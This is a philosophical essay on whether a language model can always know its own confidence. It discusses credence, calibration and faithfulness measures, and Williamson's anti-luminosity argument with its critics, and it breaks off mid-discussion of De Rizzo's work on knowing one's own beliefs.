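# Whether a language model can always know how confident it is: anti-luminosity, credences and second-order calibration

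## What a language model's confidence could be, and what knowing it would mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program repeatedly draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The answer can include statements of confidence, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "about 80%", and people who ask it medical or legal questions use those statements to decide what to check.

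It is an open question whether a language model's statements about its confidence report anything, and whether a model could always get them right. A condition is luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are in it, and the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that almost no condition is luminous. Having a certain degree of confidence seems to be an ordinary condition, so his argument, if it works, should apply to people and to any machine that has degrees of confidence. It remains unsettled whether language models have them, and which number inside a model would be its degree of confidence.

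### Credence, calibration and faithfulness

A credence is a degree of belief, measured as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France believes it very strongly. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, point out that this differs from believing there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France, which would be an odd opinion about chances. The number measures how strongly a person holds the belief and isn't part of what they believe.

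Calibration is a match between confidence and accuracy across a whole set of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated on its own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the usual definition in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, which is that a fraction p of the predictions a calibrated predictor makes with confidence p are correct. A model that attaches 0.7 to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

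Faithfulness compares stated confidence with the model's own internal confidence, and the facts do not come into it. *MetaFaith* (2025) contains a common way of scoring it. A response such as "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" makes two assertions, one flat and one hedged. Each assertion A gets a score for how decisive the wording is, dec(A), and a score for the model's internal confidence, conf(A), both between 0 and 1. The faithfulness of the response is then

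F = 1 − the average of |dec(A) − conf(A)| over its assertions.

Turning a hedge such as "I think" into a number requires deciding whether to go by how readers interpret it or how the model uses it. Most studies go by how decisive the wording sounds to human readers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, instead took what "I think" stands for in a given model to be the average internal confidence of the sentences in which that model writes it. Across 13 models, these averages carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset and less well to other datasets, so the level of confidence a hedge stands for in a model, if there is one, varies with the subject.

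A model's stated confidence can be calibrated but unfaithful, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers 100 film questions, such as "Who directed *Fight Club*?", and gets 70 right. For each answer, its internal confidence is 0.95 and it states 70%. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its faithfulness score is 1 − |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.75. If it stated 95% each time instead, with the same answers and internal confidence, its faithfulness would rise to 1, but only 70% of the claims it made at 95% would be true. A developer could get the calibrated version by training the model to write "70%" after every answer about films, even if that statement didn't depend on the model's internal state.

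### Candidates for a model's credence

The film example assumed a figure of 0.95, but it is not obvious where such a figure would come from. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) list three methods that researchers use: asking the model for a number, sampling its answers repeatedly, and reading its output probabilities. They add probes of the network's interior as a more exploratory option. The number a model gives when asked is the report whose accuracy is in doubt, so it is a poor standard for judging that accuracy. Keeling and Street also point out that the program draws this number at random from several the model might have produced, so it is a matter of chance whether the report matches the model's credence, if it has one.

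Invented numbers show how much the five remaining candidates can differ. Suppose the model is asked who directed *Fight Club* and gives these probabilities to complete answers: "David Fincher" 0.52, "It was David Fincher" 0.16, "Fincher" 0.12, "Quentin Tarantino" 0.10, "Sofia Coppola" 0.05 and "I'm not sure" 0.05.

| Candidate | How a researcher gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in "David Fincher" | 0.52 |
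| Probability of all wordings | Add up the three answers that name Fincher | 0.80 |
| Agreement among samples | Ask ten times; nine answers name Fincher | 0.90 |
| Probability of "true" | Ask whether "David Fincher" is true or false; divide the probability of "true" (0.76) by that of "true" and "false" together (0.80) | 0.95 |
| Probe | Feed the model's internal activations to a simple classifier that researchers trained on other questions | 0.70 |

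Several of these values depend on settings that have little to do with the model. A long answer gets a low token probability merely because it is long, so researchers often take the geometric mean over its tokens, which would turn 0.52 into 0.72 for a two-token answer. Agreement among samples approaches 0.80 over many runs, but only if the program draws from the model's unmodified probabilities. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. If we treat each answer as a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the share for Fincher to 0.95. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, normally 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens. They think this removes the distortion, but they find no explanation of why a credence should show up in the spread of answers.

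They object first to the simplest way of reading credence from output probabilities, then to successive repairs. Equating credence with the probability of "yes" ignores other forms of assent, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up every form of assent still leaves some probability on irrelevant words (their examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke"), so assent and denial don't sum to 1. Dividing by the total for assent and denial fixes the sum but discards "probably" and "perhaps", which do express attitudes to the proposition. Nobody has a rule for merging a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. The probabilities can also change with the wording of the question, for example between "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

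Hofweber and colleagues defend almost exactly the ratio that Keeling and Street reject. They define the model's credence in p as

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent when the prompt is "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent. They leave out hedged replies on purpose. "I am quite sure that p", on their analysis, amounts to "p, and I am quite sure of it", and the second half is a comment on the speaker's own state. Whether the comment fits the credence is a separate matter, and they suggest that a mismatch may count as a kind of incoherence. That seems the better policy for anyone studying self-knowledge: if hedges helped to fix the credence, a model's hedges would be partly right by definition. The definition does assume that the model answers sincerely, and it gives no answer to the objection about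 rephrased questions.

Even the simplest candidate for a model's confidence is not fully defined until the surrounding text is specified. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models unchanged and varied the preceding text. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) also found that estimates from hidden states, token probabilities and repeated sampling disagreed about the same passages of reasoning, although part of that disagreement may come from how they rescaled a log-probability to lie between 0 and 1.

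The earlier model that stated 70% counted as unfaithful because its internal confidence was 0.95, which is the probability-of-"true" figure in the table. Measured against the probe, the same statement is exactly faithful. If the model had instead written "highly likely", and that label covers confidences from 0.8 to 0.9, the label would only just fit the figure summed over wordings. The token probability and the probe fall below that band, and the probability of "true" lies above it. Whether the model knows its confidence therefore has no answer until someone specifies which of these quantities they mean. A claim that models do or don't know their confidence should be read as a claim about one of them, measured in one particular way.

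### Whether models have credences at all

Perhaps none of the five is a credence, because language models have no credences. Keeling and Street hold that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about their internal states, and they know that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a well-calibrated person. Taken literally, a credence is a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, and it is the same kind of state in models as in people, even if the underlying mechanisms differ.

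The argument that models have such states is an inference to the best explanation. A model can navigate a simulated environment through text commands and then describe the layout, and degrees of confidence about the environment would explain this ability. Keeling and Street call the inference too quick because a grasp of statistical patterns in text might also explain the ability. Probes offer some support, since they can predict better than chance from a model's activations whether a statement is true. But a probe would also succeed if the network had something like desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, and a belief-like state that marks statements as true or false need not come in degrees. Keeling and Street conclude that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

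Hofweber and colleagues start from what beliefs are for. A belief that you are a head chef is defective if you aren't one, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are. If a model has only learned to predict text, the function of its internal states is to predict text, and a false picture of the world can serve that function if it predicts the text well. So such a model may represent the world without believing anything about it. Further training can change the function of these states, for instance when human raters reward truthful answers and developers adjust the network accordingly. But Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters reward what they take to be true, which may be false. Even if the argument shows that a trained assistant has beliefs, it doesn't establish which number measures their strength.

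The newest evidence is behavioural. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one inferred number per case could predict a model's responses to 16 prompts. They used 500 cases from each of three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, a bet or a choice under stated costs. For the most capable models, the inferred number ranked held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. It did much worse for weaker models. For the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance.

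This is good evidence that a single belief-like quantity organises the behaviour of strong models, at least on yes-or-no questions. It is weaker evidence that the models report this quantity accurately, because Smolin and Wilder's statistical model assumes that the average stated probability equals the inferred belief. A language model that always overstated its confidence would be assigned a higher inferred belief, and the error could show up only indirectly, in bets and decisions that switched at the wrong thresholds. The strongest model they plotted came closest to switching at the thresholds given in its instructions. Someone who thinks credences must be inner causes can accept all these results and still decline to call the quantity a credence, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge.

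They also ask whose belief it is, since the same network can run in many conversations at once. When they had two models reason several times about the same case and then give probabilities, the particular stretch of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers. A credence may therefore belong more to a model in the middle of one conversation than to the model in general, and further reasoning can change it before the model reports it.

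The other standing objection to saying that models have credences is that they are incoherent. An agent who gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to its only alternative will pay 1.1 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, look for such guaranteed losses both across separate chats and within one chat. The choice between the two again determines whose credences are being tested. They also report that models generally break Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. It is debatable how much this incoherence counts against models having credences. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows that an agent can truthfully hold beliefs that do not add up to a valid probability distribution, and people presumably have credences even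 though they are not coherent either.

### Three questions about one's own confidence

Grant that the model in the film example has a credence, and let it be 0.95. Three questions about it are easy to run together:

- What is my credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?
- What credence does my evidence support?
- How often am I right about things like this?

A model could say it is 0.95 confident in an answer, have an actual credence of 0.85, and be right 70 times in 100 when it states that confidence. Its stated confidence is faithful if it matches the credence, and calibrated if it matches the track record. A probe that researchers train to predict whether answers are correct is also fitted to the track record, and it may predict well without measuring anything the model uses as a degree of belief.

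Much of the philosophy that sounds relevant here is about what the evidence supports, which Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes from reliability using two cases. A reader who trusts a textbook that happens to be full of fabrications is rational but unreliable, while someone who believes a crank's prophecies against all the evidence is irrational but reliable if the crank really can see the future. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defines higher-order uncertainty as uncertainty about what opinions one should have. If C is a person's actual credences and P is the credences that their evidence warrants, higher-order uncertainty is doubt about P, and being overconfident is being more confident than P allows. Giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads isn't overconfident, even if it lands tails.

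Doubt about C, a person's actual credences, is different from doubt about P, the rational ones. In the 2018 paper's worked example, the person has the same actual credences in every possibility they consider, so they are certain what their credences are and unsure only whether those are the right ones. Dorst notes in the later paper that a person can be rational, know their own credences exactly, and still be unsure whether those credences are rational. Assuming that people know their own C simplifies the study of P, but Williamson's argument puts that assumption in doubt. Someone who is 0.6 confident that their credence in q is at least 0.8 has a second-order credence, a credence about their own credence, and this too can be well or badly calibrated.

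Knowing one's credence takes more than reporting it correctly. A model might write "about 80%" after every answer. If its credence is the summed probability of all wordings of an answer, its report about *Fight Club* is exactly right, but only by luck, since it would have written the same thing at a credence of 0.3. A report that expresses knowledge could not easily have been wrong. If "highly likely" covers credences from 0.8 upward and the model's credence is 0.80, a slightly different prompt might have made "highly likely" false.

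## The argument that no one can always know how confident they are

At a credence of 0.80, the label "highly likely" is only just true. Williamson built a general argument on cases like this in chapter 4 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). His earlier paper *Cognitive homelessness* describes a recurring temptation in philosophy to suppose that there is some realm in which nothing is hidden from us. Descartes thought each person's own mind was such a realm, and Williamson argued against this old view.

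The argument applies to nearly every condition that people have thought to be luminous. Berker's *Luminosity Regained* lists being in pain, feeling cold, having a certain belief, using two words with the same meaning, and being in a situation where it is rational to do something. The only exceptions are trivial conditions, such as the condition that one exists, which holds in every case. Luminosity requires only that people be in a position to know their own states, which means that they do know the answer if they have done what they can to settle the question.

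### From dawn to noon

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold. Her feelings change so gradually that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. Call the situation at dawn case 0, the situation a millisecond later case 1, and so on up to case n at noon. If the morning lasts six hours, n is 21.6 million. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out four claims about the woman that cannot all be true:

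- **Luminosity:** if she feels cold in case i, she knows in case i that she feels cold.
- **Margin for error:** if she knows in case i that she feels cold, she feels cold in case i + 1.
- **Start:** she feels cold in case 0.
- **End:** she does not feel cold in case n.

She feels cold in case 0, so by luminosity she knows in case 0 that she does. Margin for error then implies that she feels cold in case 1. By luminosity she knows in case 1 that she feels cold, so by margin for error she feels cold in case 2. Repeating these two steps n times in total shows that she feels cold in case n, at noon, which contradicts the end claim.

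The start and end claims are true by the description of the morning, so either luminosity or margin for error must be false. Williamson rejects luminosity. If there is a last case in which the woman feels cold, margin for error implies that she doesn't know it then, but she may have known it for almost the whole time before. If she believes in the last case that she feels cold, her belief is true but not secure enough to be knowledge.

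One might object that nobody can decide how she feels within a millisecond. Berker answers by stretching the process over a longer time, with the same number of cases, and letting the feeling change in small jumps, so that it stays the same while she decides how she feels.

### Why safe belief is not enough

Williamson defends margin for error by arguing that knowledge requires safety from error. Srinivasan gives the example of a person who looks through a window and correctly believes that it is raining, but a prankster has put a screen outside the window showing rain. The person doesn't know that it is raining, because if the rain had just stopped, they would still have believed it was raining and been wrong. In general, someone knows that a condition obtains only if it obtains in every sufficiently similar case in which they believe that it does. Srinivasan calls this belief-safety.

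Belief-safety puts no constraint on similar cases in which the person lacks the belief. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold. Then she never falsely believes that she feels cold during the morning. Her beliefs seem to satisfy belief-safety up to and including the last cold case, and if they amount to knowledge there, margin for error is false. Berker questions whether anyone can rule out such a case.

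A stronger safety principle would close the gap. In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) calls it content-safety, and it requires that what a person believes be true in all similar cases, whether or not they believe it there. Margin for error follows from this. But content-safety doesn't explain well what is wrong with lucky beliefs. Someone who guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438 doesn't know it, yet the guess meets the requirement because the sum is 438 in every possible case. Content-safety is also too demanding. Berker points out that a person looking at a green leaf can know that it is green even if it could easily have been brown, because they would then have seen a brown leaf and not believed it was green.

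The other obvious way to close the gap is to assume that if the woman believes in one case that she feels cold, she still believes it in the next. Together with belief-safety, this yields margin for error. But it also implies that at noon, when she feels hot, she still believes that she feels cold.

### Srinivasan's two repairs

Srinivasan closes the gap by considering possible cases as well as the actual ones. Even if the woman stops believing that she feels cold as soon as she stops feeling cold, she might easily have gone on believing it a moment longer. So Srinivasan assumes that whenever the woman believes in case i that she feels cold, there is a similar possible case in which she has exactly the sensations of case i + 1 and still believes that she feels cold. If she knows in case i that she feels cold, belief-safety requires her belief to be true in that possible case too. Since her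 sensations there are the same as in case i + 1, she also feels cold in case i + 1.

A fact about people supports this assumption. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999. To resist this, a defender of luminosity must hold that in the first moment of not feeling cold, the woman lacks even a disposition to believe that she feels cold.

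Berker objects that applying such an assumption repeatedly leads to a possible person who feels extremely hot but believes she feels cold, and he doubts that anyone could be like that. Srinivasan replies that a chain of small similarities can end very far from where it began. The person at the far end might have undergone prolonged psychological priming, and the mere possibility of such a person doesn't undermine what anyone knows on an ordinary morning.

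The repair through dispositions fails if feeling cold and believing that one feels cold cannot come apart, as some philosophers hold. For them, Srinivasan develops a repair through degrees of confidence, which Williamson had also proposed. It replaces belief-safety with a stricter condition:

**Confidence-safety** is the principle that if someone knows with confidence c that a condition holds, then it holds in every sufficiently similar case where their confidence that it holds is at most slightly lower than c.

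Srinivasan again needs a bridge premise to connect one case to the next. If the woman has confidence c in case i that she feels cold, there is a similar possible case in which her sensations are those of case i + 1 and her confidence is at most slightly lower. Margin for error follows by the same steps as before. It no longer matters whether her belief ends exactly when she stops feeling cold. Suppose belief requires a confidence of at least 0.70, and hers is 0.70 in the last case in which she feels cold and 0.69 in the next. In the next case she no longer believes that she feels cold, but her confidence in this falsehood is still 0.69.

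Srinivasan supports confidence-safety with a version of the well-known fake-barn example. A woman looks at two rows of what appear to be barns. The front row is real and the back row is fake. She is 70% confident that the front row consists of barns, which is just enough for belief, and 69% confident about the back row, which is not quite enough. She therefore has no false beliefs, but it would be odd to say that she knows the front row is real.

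Berker thinks confidence-safety is too strong a requirement. He imagines a person whose confidence that she feels cold falls exactly as her sensation of cold does, and drops below the threshold for belief at the moment she stops feeling cold. It seems absurd to him to call her beliefs unreliable. He also considers a warning light that turns red above a certain temperature. No physical light changes colour instantly, but we can build one that we are right to rely on.

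Srinivasan answers that confidence can track the facts exactly without being reliable. Her character Henry watches glasses fill, and his confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full. When the glass is only a fifth full, he is still 20% confident in something obviously false, so his judgement is poor. Henrietta, a better judge, is a harder case for Srinivasan. She watches glasses drain, and her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway point, then climbs steeply and reaches 80%, her threshold for belief, exactly at halfway. Srinivasan denies that Henrietta knows at that moment that the glass is at least half empty, because a moment earlier she was 79% confident in a falsehood and would sometimes have acted on it. Someone who agrees about the nearby error can still side with Berker and call Henrietta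 reliable enough, and no further argument in this exchange settles the disagreement.

Both repairs need an empirical claim about the subject, as Srinivasan stresses. If Henrietta's confidence jumped from 0 to 80% exactly at the halfway point, her beliefs would satisfy confidence-safety and she would always know when a glass was at least half empty. Srinivasan accepts that such creatures are possible, but she thinks the question worth asking is whether we are luminous, and our confidence doesn't jump like that. Whether anything in a machine jumps like that has to be measured.

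### Reliance and credence

On Williamson's account, a person believes something outright when they are willing to use it as a premise in practical reasoning, and their degree of confidence in it is the degree to which they rely on it. Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, adapt one of his lottery cases to illustrate how this differs from credence. A bag holds 99 red balls and one black ball. Billy knows this, and his credence that the next ball drawn will be red is 0.99. He buys a $1 ticket that pays $1,000 if the ball is black. If he had relied on the ball being red, he would have kept his dollar. Instead, he relies on the premise that red has a probability of 0.99, which makes the ticket worth $10 on average. His confidence that the ball will be red, in Williamson's sense, is therefore close to zero.

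Even a credence of 1 doesn't guarantee confidence. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, retells Williamson's story of Indira, who knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The probability that it lands tails at least once is 1, and she bets accordingly, but she cautiously avoids forming a belief about whether it will.

Goldstein and Waxman define a person's degree of confidence in p as the objective chance that the person relies on p in nearby possible situations, which makes reliance measurable, at least in principle. The definition suits language models rather well, since a program draws a model's outputs at random from known probabilities. Suppose that a model with a search tool looks up an answer unless it takes its own credence in the answer to be at least 0.8. If it skips the search in 70 of 100 runs of the same case, its reliance on "my credence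 is at least 0.8" is about 0.7. That figure is neither its credence in the answer nor its second-order credence that its credence is at least 0.8.

So Williamson's text contains no ready-made result about credences. Simply reading "confidence" as "credence" in confidence-safety does not produce one either, because the principle then loses most of its appeal. Someone who relies on a falsehood has to that extent gone wrong, but a person can have a credence of 0.79 in a falsehood without having gone wrong at all, since 21 in 100 of the claims a well-calibrated person holds at 0.79 are false. It is hard to see why having such a credence in a similar case should prevent anyone from knowing something.

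### The argument applied to credences

Credence can still take the place that feeling cold had in the argument, as the condition that someone is trying to know about. Suppose a gardener's credence that it will rain tomorrow falls from 0.95 to 0.05 in 900 steps of 0.001 as the evidence slowly changes. The condition is "my credence is at least 0.8", and reliance keeps its role in the safety principle. The four claims become:

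- **Luminosity:** if her credence is at least 0.8 in case i, she knows in case i that it is.
- **Margin for error:** if she knows in case i that her credence is at least 0.8, it is at least 0.8 in case i + 1.
- **Start:** her credence is at least 0.8 in case 0, where it is 0.95.
- **End:** her credence is not at least 0.8 in case 900, where it is 0.05.

In case 150 her credence is exactly 0.8, so luminosity implies that she knows it is at least 0.8. The margin-for-error principle then implies that it is also at least 0.8 in case 151, which contradicts the fact that her credence there is 0.799.

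The start and end claims carry over easily. They depend on a credence being an exact number at every step, which is true of a token probability but an idealisation for people.

Luminosity carries over to credences with one complication. The woman warming up could attend to her sensations without changing them much, but when the gardener asks herself how confident she is about rain, she is likely to think about the rain, and this may shift her credence. Berker's remedy of holding the state fixed while the person decides is harder to apply when deciding can change it. The series must therefore consist of settled credences, which she would keep after reflecting on them.

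The margin-for-error premise needs new support, and one possible source is Srinivasan's principles about dispositions. She states them for any condition that a person can believe themselves to be in, so they apply to "my credence is at least 0.8". Whether they are true of that condition depends on how the person finds out her credence. If the gardener goes by how sure she feels, or by imagining which bets she would accept, her disposition to believe that her credence is at least 0.8 surely doesn't vanish when her credence drops from 0.800 to 0.799. But a statistician might run 1,000 simulations of tomorrow's weather, count 800 with rain and adopt 0.800 as her credence. She knows the figure because she has just calculated it, and if only 799 had shown rain, she would have had no inclination to believe that her credence was at least 0.8. In her case the bridge premise looks false. So the argument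 may fail for people who compute their credences, though it applies to people who estimate them.

De Rizzo applies a similar argument to outright belief, using the example of a person who gradually stops believing that she feels cold. He finds the argument inconclusive because, on several accounts of self-knowledge, a person's confidence that she has a belief depends so closely on the belief itself that this confidence could drop suddenly when the belief ends.

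### Knowing an exact credence and knowing its band

What a person can know about her own credence depends on how precisely she states it. The claim "My credence is exactly 0.850" becomes false if her credence moves one step in either direction. If knowledge requires a margin of even one step, nobody who estimates their credence can know a claim like that at any point in the series. De Rizzo retells a parallel example of Williamson's about inexact perception, in which Mr Magoo looks at a tree that is 666 inches tall. He can't know that it is 666 inches tall, but he knows that it isn't 60 or 6,000.

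It is easier to know that a credence lies within a band than to know its exact value. Suppose someone's margin is 0.02, meaning that they can know a claim about their credence only if it would still be true of any credence within 0.02 of the actual one. Then they can know that their credence lies between 0.8 and 0.9 only when it is between 0.82 and 0.88. If their credence is 0.805, they may truly say that it lies in the band, but they don't know it. With a margin of 0.05 they can know it only at exactly 0.85, and with any larger margin they can't know it at all. They could still know that their credence was in some wider band, such as 0.6 to 0.95.

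Williamson's argument doesn't fix the size of the margin. The series with steps of 0.001 shows only that knowledge fails somewhere within the last thousandth above the boundary. If a model's margin were that small, it would fall short of knowledge in only 2% of the range from 0.8 to 0.9, and people using its labels could ignore the problem. With a margin of 0.04, it would fall short in 80% of the range. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on the size of the margin, which only experiments can determine.

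### The charge that the argument is a sorites

A sorites is a paradox that exploits a vague word. It seems that one hair can't make the difference between being bald and not being bald, but if we apply this premise often enough, we conclude that a man with no hair isn't bald. Wong, in a paper that Srinivasan discusses, argues that margin for error rests on such a premise. Margin for error follows from the claim that anyone who knows she feels cold does feel cold, together with the sorites premise that if she feels cold in one case, she feels cold in the next.

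Srinivasan replies that we don't have to derive margin for error that way, because it also follows from safety together with facts about dispositions. Weatherson reports a more formal reply from Williamson, which is that margin for error has "knows" in its first half but not in its second. If the woman knows in case 0 that she feels cold, it follows that she feels cold in case 1, but not that she knows it. Without luminosity, we therefore can't apply margin for error again to reach case 2.

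The gardener's series confirms the reply. Suppose she knows that her credence is at least 0.8 in cases 0 to 130, where it is 0.82 or higher, and doesn't know it in any later case. Then every instance of margin for error is true, and so are the start and end claims. The instances of a sorites premise can't all be true together with its start and end claims, so margin for error is not a sorites premise. As Weatherson notes, it doesn't follow that margin for error is true.

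Vagueness could still explain why the premise seems plausible. Berker applies a test that Williamson himself accepts: replace the vague terms with sharp ones and see whether the argument for the premise is still convincing. "Feels cold" needs sharpening, but "my credence is at least 0.8" is already sharp, so vagueness is less likely to explain the premise's plausibility in the version for credences than in the original. Srinivasan makes a similar point using the condition of feeling at least 100 units of some sensation and a person who feels exactly 100.

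"Believes", "knows" and "similar" are still vague, and in *Luminosity and Dispositions to Believe*, Larrauri Pertierra (2024) warns that a defence risks a sorites if it infers beliefs or dispositions in one case from those in another. Srinivasan's assumption avoids the crude form of this mistake, because it doesn't infer that a belief held in one case of the actual series is also held in the next. But anyone defending the bridge premise still has to show that the subject's dispositions extend across the boundary, and saying that so small a change couldn't matter is not enough.

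### What the premises require of a language model

Showing this for a language model requires deciding which cases count as similar and finding out how the model's report changes with its credence. No definition of similarity will settle which cases count. Williamson holds that judgements about similarity depend partly on judgements about what people know, and Srinivasan accepts that a determined defender of luminosity can always deny that two cases are similar. The next millisecond is an obvious choice for the woman warming up, but the choice is less obvious for a model, and different choices lead to different results.

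One option for the similar case is another sample from the same prompt. If the model's credence is the token probability of an answer after that prompt, a new sample leaves it unchanged, and only the report varies. A model with a credence of 0.95 might write "about 60%" in one run out of ten. That would be a failure of reliability, but it could occur at any credence, not only near a boundary. The margin-for-error argument needs a similar case in which the credence is different. Another sample can provide one if the relevant credence is the one the model has after reasoning, because a new run then produces new reasoning and possibly a new credence.

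A paraphrase is a closer analogue of the next millisecond in Williamson's example. A user could easily have worded the question about *Fight Club* a little differently, which might have moved the model's credence from 0.80 to 0.79. Other changes to the surrounding text can have much larger effects, as Kim and Kang's experiment with unchanged answers showed. On Williamson's morning, a small change in circumstances brings a small change in feeling, so knowledge is threatened only near the boundary. But if an ordinary change of context can take a model's credence from 0.95 to 0.6, its report of "at least 0.8" may not count as knowledge even at 0.95, unless the report would have changed too.

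The bridge premise then requires the model's tendency to give a certain report to change gradually with its credence. There is some reason to expect this, because most operations inside a language model are continuous, so a tiny change in its activations makes only a tiny change in its output probabilities. If both the credence and the report depend on those activations, the probability of writing "highly likely" might be 0.62 at a credence of 0.800 and 0.61 at 0.799 (the figures are invented). At 0.799 the model would then give a false label in 61 runs out of 100. Rewording a prompt can't produce every such step, since prompts consist of whole tokens, but a researcher could approximate the series by adjusting the activations directly.

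How a program turns these probabilities into text also matters. If it always picks the most probable label, the report can switch from "highly likely" to "likely" at a single point. Suppose that point is exactly 0.8, however the question is worded. The model then never writes a false label, and belief-safety, applied to what it writes, yields no margin for error. At the switch, the probability of "highly likely" may have fallen only from 0.501 to 0.499. If that probability measured how much the model relies on the claim about its credence, confidence-safety would restore the margin. But the probability of writing a label does not obviously measure willingness to act on it. Testing for reliance would require observing what the model does with the claim, for example whether it skips a search.

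A developer could also bypass the model's own report by using a separate program that reads the token probability of the answer and prints "at least 0.8" whenever it is 0.8 or more. Apart from rounding errors, the program would go from never printing this to always printing it at the boundary, just as Henrietta's confidence jumps there in the version where she always knows. If a model and such a program together can know anything, Williamson's argument doesn't rule out that they always know whether that token probability is at least 0.8.

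## Replies that tie beliefs about confidence to confidence itself

When a program reads a stored probability and prints a label, the label can't lag behind the probability. Many defenders of luminosity think people have a similarly close connection to their own mental states. On this view, a belief about one's own feeling is tied to the feeling so closely that the two begin and end together, unlike a measurement, which might be slightly off.

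### Beliefs that end when the state ends

Berker states the weakest connection between belief and feeling that would block the argument from belief-safety: if someone has done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold, they believe that they feel cold only if they do feel cold. The woman who warms up over a morning has done everything she can, so if the connection holds, she can't falsely believe that she feels cold, and belief-safety doesn't support the margin-for-error premise. Berker doesn't claim to have shown that the connection holds, but he objects that Williamson has to assume it doesn't, even though people have usually thought feelings luminous because they believed in such connections.

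Berker contrasts feeling cold with judging by feel whether the air outside is below some temperature. A person might stop believing that the air is that cold at the very moment it stopped being true, but only by luck, because our senses are inexact. Introspection would be just as inexact if it worked like a sense, but few defenders of luminosity think it does. To show that there is some link between feelings and beliefs about them, Berker discusses a thought experiment of Ernest Sosa's in which demons give a man experiences wildly at odds with his beliefs, so that he believes he has a splitting headache but feels no pain. Berker doubts that such a man is possible. That is plausible, but it shows only that feelings and beliefs about them can't be completely at odds. To block Williamson's argument, the link must be exact at the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold, and Berker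 leaves open whether it is.

He adds that Williamson's supporters must rule out such a link separately for each condition, which is easier to do for credences. The gardener can accept bets on rain at odds that reveal a credence of 0.8 without having any opinion about her credence, and when she does form one, nothing obvious makes it match her actual credence. The same is true of a model under Hofweber and colleagues' definition. The model's credence in rain depends on its replies to "Is it the case that it will rain?", its credence that this first credence is at least 0.8 depends on its replies to a different question, and the definition doesn't link the two sets of replies.

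### Beliefs that contain their object

Most defenders of luminosity reject confidence-safety as too demanding. In *Luminosity Guaranteed*, Barz grants it but argues that luminosity still holds. His argument relies on what David Chalmers calls direct phenomenal concepts, which contain the experiences they refer to, much as the expression "'tree'" contains the word it refers to. If a man who is warming up thinks "I am now undergoing *this*", and the concept "this" contains his present feeling of cold, his thought can't be false.

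Whether the man's thought is confidence-safe depends on whether he is still almost as confident a millisecond later, when the feeling has gone. Barz answers that the thought was about the earlier moment and remains true of it. A matching thought about the later moment would be false, but the man can't have it, because he no longer has the feeling he would need to build the concept, so he has no confidence in it at all.

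The obvious worry is that this makes self-knowledge safe by making it uninformative. Someone who puts a hand on their head and says "I am this tall" is certainly right but tells us nothing about their height. Barz replies that having an experience gives a person at least some idea of what it is like, whereas a person can point at an object with no idea what it is.

This reply helps little with credences. It isn't clear that a credence of 0.80 feels different from one of 0.79, or feels like anything. A model's output could include a pointer to the place in memory that holds the probability, and the pointer would always pick out the right number, but a reader would learn nothing from it. To write "highly likely", the model has to classify the number, and it can misclassify numbers near a boundary. Barz's account has the same limit. The ordinary belief "I am undergoing a feeling of cold" uses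 a standing concept, and he doesn't claim that it is safe.

### De Rizzo's threshold and matching principles

In a paper that appeared in December 2025, De Rizzo asks whether someone who believes something is in a position to know that they believe it. He also asks the weaker question of whether belief is "bright", meaning that whoever has a belief is in a position to believe that they have it.

He first sets aside Williamson's argument about knowing that one knows. Mr Magoo, looking at a tree that is 666 inches tall, knows that it isn't 1 inch tall. He also knows that he can't rule out a height one inch from the true one. If he always knows what he knows, then he knows that he knows the tree isn't 1 inch tall. He wouldn't know this if the tree were 2 inches tall, so he can conclude that it isn't 2 inches tall. By repeating the reasoning, he comes to know that the tree isn't 666 inches tall,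 which is impossible because nobody can know something false. If we replace "knows" with "believes" throughout, Magoo ends up with a false belief, which isn't a contradiction.

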